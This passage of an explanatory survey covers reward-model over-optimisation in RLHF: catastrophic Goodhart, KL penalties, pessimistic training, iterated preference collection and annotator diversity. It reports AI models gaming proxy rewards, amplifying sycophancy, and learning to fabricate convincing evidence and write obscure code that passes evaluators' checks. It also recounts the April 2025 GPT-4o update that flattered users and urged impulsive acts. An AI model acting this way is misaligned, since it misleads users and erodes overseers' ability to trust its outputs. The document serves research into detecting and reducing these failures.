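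Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then turn up once in a billion responses. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, gains at least 10 points of average reward. The next table gives the KL distance this requires, and compares it with an exponential tail, where the chance of an error above t is e^(−t):

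| Errors sought | How often the new policy makes them | KL distance, power law | KL distance, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| above 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |

In every row, the policy gains at least 10 points of proxy reward. With the exponential tail, the KL distance stays near 10 nats however the policy achieves this. With the power law, the policy can achieve a gain of any size with a KL distance close to zero by seeking rarer and larger errors. If true quality is light-tailed, such a small KL distance also means that average quality barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although quality ends up at the base policy's level and not below it.

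*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also models the measure as the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors have only a weak effect in this model, but if the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty barely penalises some bad policies, though training may not find them. With a fixed penalty, they think it more likely that reward and KL distance both grow, which leaves room for quality to improve. They are more worried about systems that adjust the penalty to hold KL distance at a target, because making rare errors more extreme is then an effective way to keep raising the reward.

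If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality under the optimal policy grows without bound as optimisation strength λ increases. The proof of failure doesn't require this independence.

Independence is a strong condition, and an example from Kwa and colleagues shows why weaker ones aren't enough. In the example, quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Responses within one standard deviation of average quality get a light-tailed error that is zero on average, and all other responses are scored perfectly. The proxy is therefore right on average at every level of quality. Even so, the highest scores come almost entirely from middling responses with large positive errors, so choosing still higher scores can't raise the average quality of the chosen responses above that range.

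To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with Starling, and the rewards looked approximately normally distributed. Rewards for random strings of tokens also looked approximately normal with the Pythia model, but the result for Starling was ambiguous. They then searched for inputs that Starling would overrate. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward, while its KL divergence from the base model would exceed 13 nats.

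Their search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it could have missed a heavy tail. But if these rewards are as light-tailed as they look, heavy tails don't explain the falling curves in Gao's experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that error and quality are related, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make a response worse. An answer padded to 800 words is an example, since the padding both raises its score and makes it worse.

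Bounding the reward would rule out the catastrophic case, but it can introduce a different error where real stakes have no natural limit. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would stop distinguishing between a large loss and a ruinous one.

### Keeping the policy close

A KL penalty and early stopping both address extremal Goodhart by keeping the policy's responses near the ones annotators compared, where the reward model is more reliable. Neither reduces the noise in the scores or corrects a mistaken preference for longer responses.

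Limiting KL distance is also an imprecise way to limit length. Suppose a policy always writes answers as long as the longest tenth of the base policy's, but is otherwise the same. Its KL distance from the base policy is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Many useful changes require a larger KL distance, so a limit loose enough to permit them will also permit a good deal of padding. This is one reason to correct for length directly, as NVIDIA does. Duan and colleagues caution that corrections aimed at a single known bias typically don't generalise well to others, and a developer has to notice the bias before correcting it.

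The type of restraint may matter too. Gao and colleagues observed that PPO's own limit on the size of each update seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty for distance from the starting model, though they did not know why.

### Discounting scores that might be wrong

Pessimism is a more selective approach that trusts a score less where the reward model could easily be wrong. Some versions train several reward models and discount responses that the models score differently. Ono and colleagues propose SignCert-PO, which takes less compute and needs only one reward model.

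The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its proxy reward minus the group's average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so a wrong sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction. SignCert-PO calculates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change before the sign flipped:

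Δ = |advantage| / distance between the response's features and the group's average features

The features are the numbers that the final layer turns into a score. A response has a small Δ if it barely beats the group's average but its features are very different from the rest. The method then multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the degree of caution. If Δ is ten times ε, the response keeps 90% of its weight. If Δ equals ε, the response has no influence, and if Δ is smaller than ε, its influence reverses. The method sets ε for each batch so that a chosen share of responses has a Δ below ε.

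Ono and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning and three earlier methods. A reward model acted as the gold judge for the policies with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 Nano did so for the larger ones. The figures are win rates, in per cent, against answers written by people:

| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Best of three earlier methods | SignCert-PO |
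|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

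On the AlpacaFarm instructions, ordinary reinforcement learning made both models worse than they were before training, while SignCert-PO made them better. Its lead is large for two of the small policies, but an earlier method clearly beat it on the third. For the 3-billion-parameter models, its lead over the best earlier method is smaller than the variation between training runs.

Ono and colleagues also compared the methods under somewhat more favourable conditions than in real use. They chose every method's settings by gold win rate, which a developer training on human preferences can't measure as freely. The benefit was greatest when the proxy was trained on the least data, about 116,000 comparisons, and shrank as they added more.

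In the summarisation test with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, ordinary training reached its highest gold reward at around 100 nats. SignCert-PO, the pessimistic method, finished above that peak, so it did better than stopping ordinary training at the best point. It still needed the KL penalty, because the gold reward collapsed under both methods when the penalty was very weak (λ = 1,000). With λ at 100 or 200, SignCert-PO did better than ordinary training at the same penalty.

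Another 2026 method, by Duan and colleagues, changes the reward model itself. It builds each reward from a few non-negative factors and represents each factor as a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. The restriction on the factors is meant to discourage the model from relying on incidental features such as length. Duan and colleagues report less over-optimisation and better performance on unfamiliar data than strong alternatives.

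All pessimistic methods depend on their uncertainty estimates being high where the reward model is wrong. If long answers won nearly every comparison in the training data, the reward model's preference for length will persist under small changes to its parameters, and other reward models trained on the same labels will probably share it. SignCert-PO would then treat a padded answer's high score as reliable.

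### Collecting new comparisons as the policy moves

Developers can also collect new comparisons of the policy's responses as it changes, retrain the reward model on them and then continue training the policy. In the length example, annotators would soon be comparing answers of 400 and 800 words, and their choices would show where the effect of length on quality departs from the reward model's straight line.

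The estimate of what k rounds are worth follows from Gao's reinforcement-learning formula, d(α − β ln d). Split the distance d into k rounds of length d/k, each with a new reward model. Each round gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and there are k of them:

total gain = d(α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k

The first term on the right is the gain from a single round, so the extra rounds add βd ln k. The second round adds 0.69 × βd, the third 0.41 × βd and the fourth 0.29 × βd. The α term doesn't change, so in this model fresh comparisons don't recover anything lost to regressional Goodhart.

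The derivation assumes that α and β stay fixed and that distances add up. It also assumes that each round starts again on the steep first part of the curve, where Gao's formula is least reliable. Taken literally, it implies that using more and shorter rounds could bring unlimited improvement.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, tests the practice but not the formula. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions. The proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters. The researchers varied whether the comparisons, the reward models or the policy carried over from earlier rounds.

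The best recipe pooled all comparisons collected so far and restarted training from the base policy each round. After one round, the gold reward turned negative beyond about 200 nats, but with later reward models it stayed positive even at large distances. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did no better than using the latest one, at least with the smaller proxies.

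The levelling-off after about three rounds fits the logarithm in Gao's estimate, but the other results fit it poorly. The estimate assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy. When Wolf and colleagues trained that way, the policy over-optimised early and never recovered, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. In the method that worked, each round started from the base policy, so the distances did not accumulate across rounds. The improvement came from a better reward model, which would appear in Gao's formula as a change in α or β, the constants he held fixed.

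Part of that improvement came from having more data. Pooling adds comparisons with every round, and 1,000 comparisons is fewer than the roughly 2,000 that Gao's proxies needed to clearly beat guessing. Recency also helped, since reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons, with no more data than the first round had, did much better than the first round's model.

A practical approach would then be to keep the old comparisons, collect new ones on the current policy's output, and restart from the base policy. Restarting may give up some gains, because no round can build on the last policy's progress. Wolf and colleagues tried a compromise that starts each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its finished policy. It improved steadily, and more so with the larger proxy, but within four rounds it did not catch up with restarting from the base policy.

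The gold model in these simulations gives every bad answer a low score, but human annotators may not. If they prefer 800-word answers to 400-word ones, each new round of comparisons trains the reward model to score longer answers higher.

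## How a bias most annotators share grows in training

One bias that most annotators might share is a preference for long answers. A better-studied one leads to sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a false claim because the user believes it. Some researchers also use "sycophancy" to mean flattery and uncritical emotional support.

Suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can. A sycophantic answer agrees, and a corrective one explains that it can't. If annotators choose the sycophantic answer slightly more often than the corrective one, the reward model learns a slight preference for agreement. Training can turn that preference into a large change in behaviour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens.

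### From 62% of labels to 76% of answers

Suppose 62% of the labels favour the agreeing answer over the corrective one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. For simplicity, we assume that all agreeing answers get the same reward and all corrective answers get 0.5 less. If the base policy agrees 30% of the time, the odds of agreement are 3 to 7, and the optimal-policy formula multiplies them by exp(0.5 × λ). The last column of the table shows the results if 62% of the labels favour correction instead.

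| Optimisation strength (λ) | Policy agrees, if labels favour agreement | Policy agrees, if labels favour correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 21% |
| 2 | 54% | 14% |
| 4 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 98% | 0.3% |

At λ = 4, the policy agrees with the user more often than the annotators favoured agreement. A KL limit would probably not prevent this, because the policy is only 0.45 nats from the base policy, and a policy that always agreed would be only 1.2 nats away.

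This calculation does not depend on the number of annotators. A larger pool from the same population only reduces the standard error on the 62%, from about five percentage points with 100 labels to about half a point with 10,000. Recruiting people from other populations helps only if it changes the 62%. If the newcomers favoured the agreeing answer 20% of the time, they would have to supply about 29% of all labels to bring the overall share down to half.

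### The covariance theorem

Real responses vary in reward, so Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result. Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. For any prompt:

change in agreement rate = Cov(A, exp(λ × reward)) / Z

The covariance is over responses drawn from the base policy, and Z is the average of exp(λ × reward) over the same responses. The optimal-policy formula gives the new agreement rate as the base policy's average of A × exp(λ × reward)/Z. Subtracting the old agreement rate leaves the covariance divided by Z. Agreement therefore increases exactly when the average of exp(λ × reward) is higher for the base policy's agreeing responses than for its corrective ones.

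In the example at λ = 1, the reward is 0 for correcting and 0.5 for agreeing. Z is then 0.3 × 1.65 + 0.7 = 1.19, and the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.136. Dividing the covariance by Z gives 0.114, so the agreement rate rises from 30% to 41%. The theorem applies to any behaviour we can score, including padding.

When λ is small, exp(λ × reward) is close to 1 + λ × reward, and the formula simplifies:

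change in agreement rate ≈ λ × p(1 − p) × mean gap

Here p is the base policy's agreement rate, and the mean gap is the average reward of agreeing responses minus the average reward of corrective ones. This gives the mean-gap condition that weak optimisation increases agreement if the mean gap is positive. In the example, the approximation gives a rise of 10.5 points, close to the exact 11.4.

The factor p(1 − p) is tiny if the base policy almost never agrees with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base policy confident in its knowledge is largely unaffected. This seems right only for weak optimisation. With a gap of 0.5, a base policy that agrees 1% of the time would agree 7% of the time at λ = 4 and 60% at λ = 10.

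For best-of-n, the change is n × Cov(A, Uⁿ⁻¹), where U is the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than the given one. The change therefore depends on how responses rank, not on how far apart their scores are. In the two-score example, best-of-4 returns an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the four draws agrees, which happens 76% of the time. The result would be the same if the gap between the two scores were only 0.05. Among real responses, other differences in score would partly mask such a small gap.

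### Which labels produce the gap

Only comparisons between an agreeing and a corrective response can show which kind annotators prefer. Shapira and colleagues measure labeller bias by averaging over all such pairs:

B = average of ln[P / (1 − P)]

P is the chance that annotators prefer the agreeing response in a pair. If their preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, each term equals the gap between the two responses' rewards, so B equals the mean gap. Weak optimisation then increases sycophancy whenever B is positive.

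B can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses win 62% of their comparisons with corrective ones, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only one in 200. Agreement still wins 56% of comparisons overall, but B is 0.9 × 0.49 − 0.1 × 5.29, or about −0.09. Very weak optimisation would therefore slightly reduce agreement. But by λ = 1, training has nearly eliminated the fawning responses and promoted the other agreeing ones, raising the agreement rate from 30% to 39%. The mean gap can therefore give the wrong direction of change under strong optimisation, because the exponential weight depends heavily on the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues give an example of the opposite reversal, in which agreement rises at first but a few very high-scoring corrections eventually reduce it.

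Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model. If they don't, the mean gap is provably at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting P, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If δ is 10% and the average error is two percentage points, a B of 0.49 guarantees a mean gap of at least 0.27. If the average error is five points, the bound is below zero, so it doesn't guarantee a gap.

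The bias is towards whatever the user believes, so B can be positive for users on both sides of an argument. A pool balanced between two political camps could still train a model to agree with users from either camp.

Annotators might favour answers that agree with a user's misconception because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the misconception. If shared misconceptions matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that using separate people for the two jobs would produce less sycophantic models, but they do not test this.

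### Subtracting the gap

Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief:

penalty = (1/λ) × ln(M₁/M₀), or zero if that is negative

M₁ is the average of exp(λ × reward) among the base policy's agreeing responses, and M₀ is the same average among its corrective ones. In the example, the penalty is 0.5 at every λ, which exactly cancels the gap and keeps the agreement rate at 30%. Among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy, the penalised one is uniquely the closest in KL divergence to the policy ordinary training would produce.

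The penalty stops agreement from growing but leaves the base policy's original 30% in place. To use it, a developer also needs to know which prompts contain a false belief and to have a reliable detector of agreement. Users often only imply what they believe, and a response can endorse a belief through what it leaves out. The detector would then be another imperfect proxy whose errors training could exploit. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

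### Tests on real reward models

They did test how often public reward models favour agreement. The prompts were factual questions where the user either added a wrong guess or challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to correct the user. Three reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

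The reward models scored agreeing responses higher on average than corrective ones on 30–40% of prompts, and larger reward models did no better than smaller ones. As predicted, increasing n in best-of-n sampling raised sycophancy on these prompts and lowered it on prompts where corrective responses scored higher on average. A public Llama 3 model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the model it started from. This can happen even though corrective responses scored higher on most prompts, because the effect of training also depends on the size of the reward gap on each prompt and on how often the base policy agrees.

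The instructions may have affected style as well as content, so some of the measured gap could come from a preference for encouraging, confident prose. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for this preference.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) measures something similar in other reward models. It counts how often a model that first scores the right answer higher switches to a wrong answer once the user suggests it. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the rate ranged from 12% on one set of questions to 51% on a set of mathematics problems. Removing the internal direction associated with agreement often lowered the rate, in one model from 36.5% to 16% on one benchmark, but it raised another model's rate from 76% to 89% on the mathematics problems.

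### Do human labels favour agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave the idea its first substantial support in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset using 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict which response annotators had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also helped a response win.

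They then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Five crowd workers who had not written the prompts also judged each pair of answers, and they too became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, so this was probably partly because they could not tell which answer was right.

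More recent evidence is weaker. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade agreement in three human preference datasets. HH-RLHF comes from crowd workers, Chatbot Arena from users of a public website, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries. The last column leaves out ties.

| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more | Equally | Less | Share favouring agreement |
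|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

In the worked example, a share of 59% would raise the policy's agreement rate from 30% to about 64% at λ = 4, and a share of 52% would raise it to about 39%. These figures probably overstate the danger, because users are often right and much of the preference for agreement in the data concerns valid claims. For false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment the difference was −2.3 points, so annotators slightly favoured correction.

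Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that representative pools may better capture people's dislike of undeserved agreement. Their comparison of datasets is encouraging but can't isolate the effect of the pool, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and what annotators were asked to judge.

Most sycophancy may start before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models, using three benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, the stage before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. OLMo 3's score for echoing users' opinions rose by a further 12 points in a later stage that used checkable rewards.

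This is compatible with the covariance theorem, which allows training to increase or decrease agreement, but it is evidence against the simple claim that human labels make an honest model sycophantic. However, fine-tuning data often include text from earlier chat models, which may have become sycophantic through their own preference training.

Replacing the annotators with an AI judge doesn't reliably remove the bias. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the choices of a language model following Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. The reward model still rewarded sycophancy, which the constitution explicitly discourages.

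Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tracked how such a bias grew during training. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement. For each value, they trained one 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a rubric that emphasised it and another against a rubric that emphasised its opposite. The difference in inappropriate agreement between the two groups was 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. For 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

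### Wrong answers that evaluators accept

Optimisation might also make a model better at exploiting mistakes that evaluators tend to make. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the results, and gave them three minutes per question and ten per program. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the evaluators accepted.

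| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | False-positive rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Depending on the set-up, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after the models were trained, so averaging their verdicts would have left much of this error in place.

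A later check casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered, and that the reward model did not see the stories at all. Neither the reward model nor the model it was used to train could learn much about correctness, so training could reward little besides persuasive writing.

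Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer Llama model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they truncated the stories again but kept the newer model, it learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. They did not rerun the human evaluation, the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment, where truncation affected about a third of the problems.

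Wen and colleagues said they deliberately limited the reward model's information because real evaluators often can't check everything. The original results may still be a fair guide to tasks where evaluators are limited in this way, but they are poor evidence that RLHF misleads people when the reward model has the information it needs.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues distinguish between feedback given by annotators, who judge answers as a job, and feedback given by users about their own conversations. They accept that training on user feedback has already caused trouble in a real product. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI gives its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

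OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

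A modest change in weighting can reverse which behaviour earns more reward. Suppose the primary reward scores correcting the user 0.4 points above agreeing, while user feedback scores agreeing 0.5 points above correcting. Once user feedback gets more than 44% of the weight, agreeing earns a higher combined reward, and further training pushes the policy towards it.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in A/B tests seemed to like the new version. These tests relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a bias towards agreement would have looked like an improvement. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before releases, and it launched the new version because the user data was positive. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and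 began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI later called the decision to launch a mistake, and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

Another OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, "across every culture and context". That variety did not prevent the model from becoming sycophantic. The users who click the feedback buttons may be much less varied than the audience, and OpenAI does not describe them. OpenAI also blames a combination of several changes, so we can't tell from this case how much it mattered who gave the feedback.

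Giving a model memory of its user can increase sycophancy without any further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a short profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of seven percentage points.

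## Who the annotators are, and how much their differences matter

A narrow annotator pool can give a reward model a single-perspective bias, a tilt towards the tastes or values of one kind of person. This matters only if people outside the pool judge differently and the difference survives training. There is evidence for both, but the average effects are fairly small, and demographic categories explain less of the disagreement than one might expect.

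### The people behind well-known models

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the judgements of about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. It asked them to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, note that training then collapsed these three judgements into a single reward.

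HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that featured in the sycophancy studies, also came from a small group. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 115 annotators made the dataset's 169,352 comparisons, an average of nearly 1,500 each. All the comparisons are in English, and only one person judged each prompt. The public data don't show which annotator made which choice, so outsiders can't check whether a few prolific annotators shaped the result.

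Less information is public about newer models. Anthropic still pays crowd workers for comparisons and NVIDIA names some of its preference datasets, but we can't tell from this who the annotators were. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also complain that providers disclose little about how they align their models. We usually have to infer a single-perspective bias in a current commercial model from its output.

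### Whose views the models express

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, compared language models' answers to US public opinion surveys with those of demographic groups. The models differed from these groups about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change, and some models trained on human feedback leaned left.

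A model's multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to how it responds when someone asks for help. Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta instead used 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or writing assistance. For each prompt they prepared a balanced answer and two that leaned towards opposite values. Most prompts concerned one of two scales. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to individual autonomy ("self-expression"). The team asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, to choose their favourite answers. They also had 21 models answer the prompts and used GPT-4o to place those answers on the same scales.

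In every country, people's preferences centred on the balanced answer but spread widely in all directions. The models' English answers fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expression side, in a region that contained only 41% of people's scores.

This is good evidence that the models are narrower than the public, but weaker evidence that annotators caused this. The models leaned less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values, which suggests that training text matters too. The researchers also chose answers that differed in values, so their survey probably shows larger differences between people than a choice between two ordinary responses would.

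### Datasets that record who judged

Researchers can't tell whether different people would have judged differently unless they know who made each judgement, and few datasets record this. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) found that only eight of 1,062 candidates were safety datasets that report both the raters' demographics and where they come from.

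Two of those eight are PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*) and the larger part of DICES (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues built after their survey, has more annotators than either.

| Dataset | People | Task | Judges per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 online workers, born in 75 countries | Talk to language models and rate their answers on a sliding scale | 1 |
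| DICES-350 | 104 US raters, after quality checks | Mark chatbot conversations as safe, unsafe or unsure | 104 |
| DICES-990 | 173 raters in the US and India, before quality checks | The same | 60–70 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Choose the best of four responses | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

PRISM's participants come from many countries but do not represent the world's population. The British and American samples have 300 people each and roughly match census figures for age, gender and ethnicity, while the groups from elsewhere are smaller. All participants spoke English, and the sample as a whole skews White, Western and educated.

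Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted what participants chose to discuss. About 11% of the coefficients were significant at a level where chance would produce about 1%, so background had some influence. Model rankings also varied by region. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, while a Mistral model of the same size ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation is probably chance, since rankings from random samples of 100 participants also varied a good deal.

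They also simulated panels choosing one model for everybody. In the US sample, panels of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by 100 people drawn from the whole sample. Panels of 100 white participants did well for the population on average but worse for non-white participants. No panel's choice could satisfy everyone, because even the most popular model had at most a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four or so they compared.

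DICES is better suited to studying disagreement, because many people judged the same conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In DICES-350, the raters' majority verdict differed from a trust and safety expert's label in 34% of conversations. Only the expert judged the conversation unsafe in 30% of all conversations, and only the majority did in 4%. A diverse pool is therefore not necessarily more cautious, at least if the developer settles disagreements by majority vote.

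### How much follows demographic groups

Saakyan and colleagues estimated how much raters' backgrounds explain their ratings in all eight datasets. In their model, a rating is the sum of the rater's general severity, the item's harmfulness and leftover variation. Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity reduced the unexplained variance in raters' severity by about 5% on average. Adding cultural zone (a grouping of countries by shared values and history) instead also reduced it by about 5%. Each addition improved the fit significantly in six of the eight datasets.

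A 5% effect is weak. Suppose two equally large groups differ just enough to account for 5% of the variance in severity, and severity follows a bell curve within each group. A random member of the stricter group would then be stricter than a random member of the other group only 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ at all.

An average over all items can still hide sharp differences on a few of them. If one group objects more to blasphemy and another to sexual content, the two could be equally severe overall but disagree about many items. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that roughly 10% of the items are culturally sensitive. Annotation that ignored culture would label these items safe, although people from at least one broad cultural group would consider them unsafe.

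*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* points towards smaller group differences. In this 2026 study, ten annotators per scenario chose the better of two actions, giving about 23,000 judgements. Annotators chose actions that showed a given trait at a consistent rate across every demographic group recorded. But this rate is also an average over many scenarios, so it doesn't rule out disagreement about particular ones.

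The choice of items also matters. *PluriHarms* (2026) points out that DICES and PRISM do not systematically target cases likely to divide people. Experts judged more than 40% of the conversations in DICES-350 to be benign, and adding raters to those would reveal little. A developer with a limited budget would probably do better to collect many varied judgements on the items that divide people and fewer on the rest.

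For Community Alignment, the best guide to annotators' differences is the 15,000-person survey that preceded it. In each of the five countries, a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values, so knowing a person's country isn't enough to tell whether they would prefer, say, a traditional answer or a secular one.

### Varied annotators need varied responses

Recruiting varied annotators has little effect if all the responses they compare are alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate answer is secular, religious annotators can only indicate which one they dislike least, however many of them are recruited.

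Developers usually get candidate responses by sampling independently from one or more models. Across the 60 everyday prompts, a set of four responses sampled this way included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average, and one expressing survival values 30% of the time. At the 15% rate, an annotator who judged six sets would have a 38% chance of never seeing a traditional response.

Choosing words more randomly did not reliably help, because differently worded answers can express the same values. The researchers instead had one model write four responses together, with an instruction to "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the two rates to 60% and 53%. At a 60% rate, the chance of seeing no traditional answer in six sets falls to 0.4%.

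They then tested whether this changed what a model could learn. They took prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o label the preferred response according to a single value, such as traditional over secular, so that the simulated annotator applied the same clear preference to every comparison. With ordinary candidate responses, fine-tuned Llama models beat the originals on that value only about half the time, even when the candidates were PRISM's own responses from 21 different models. With negatively correlated candidates, the fine-tuned models won about 70–90% of the time.

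The same judge supplied the labels and evaluated the results, so these win rates may overstate how well the models would satisfy real people. That is less likely to explain the gap between ordinary and varied candidates, since the judge was the same for both. The models could evidently write traditional answers when asked, but rarely did so by default.

As in the length example, held-out comparisons would have the same gaps, so they wouldn't reveal the problem. To avoid these gaps, Community Alignment uses negatively correlated sampling for three of the four opening responses. The fourth is an ordinary Llama response.

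### What annotators disagree about

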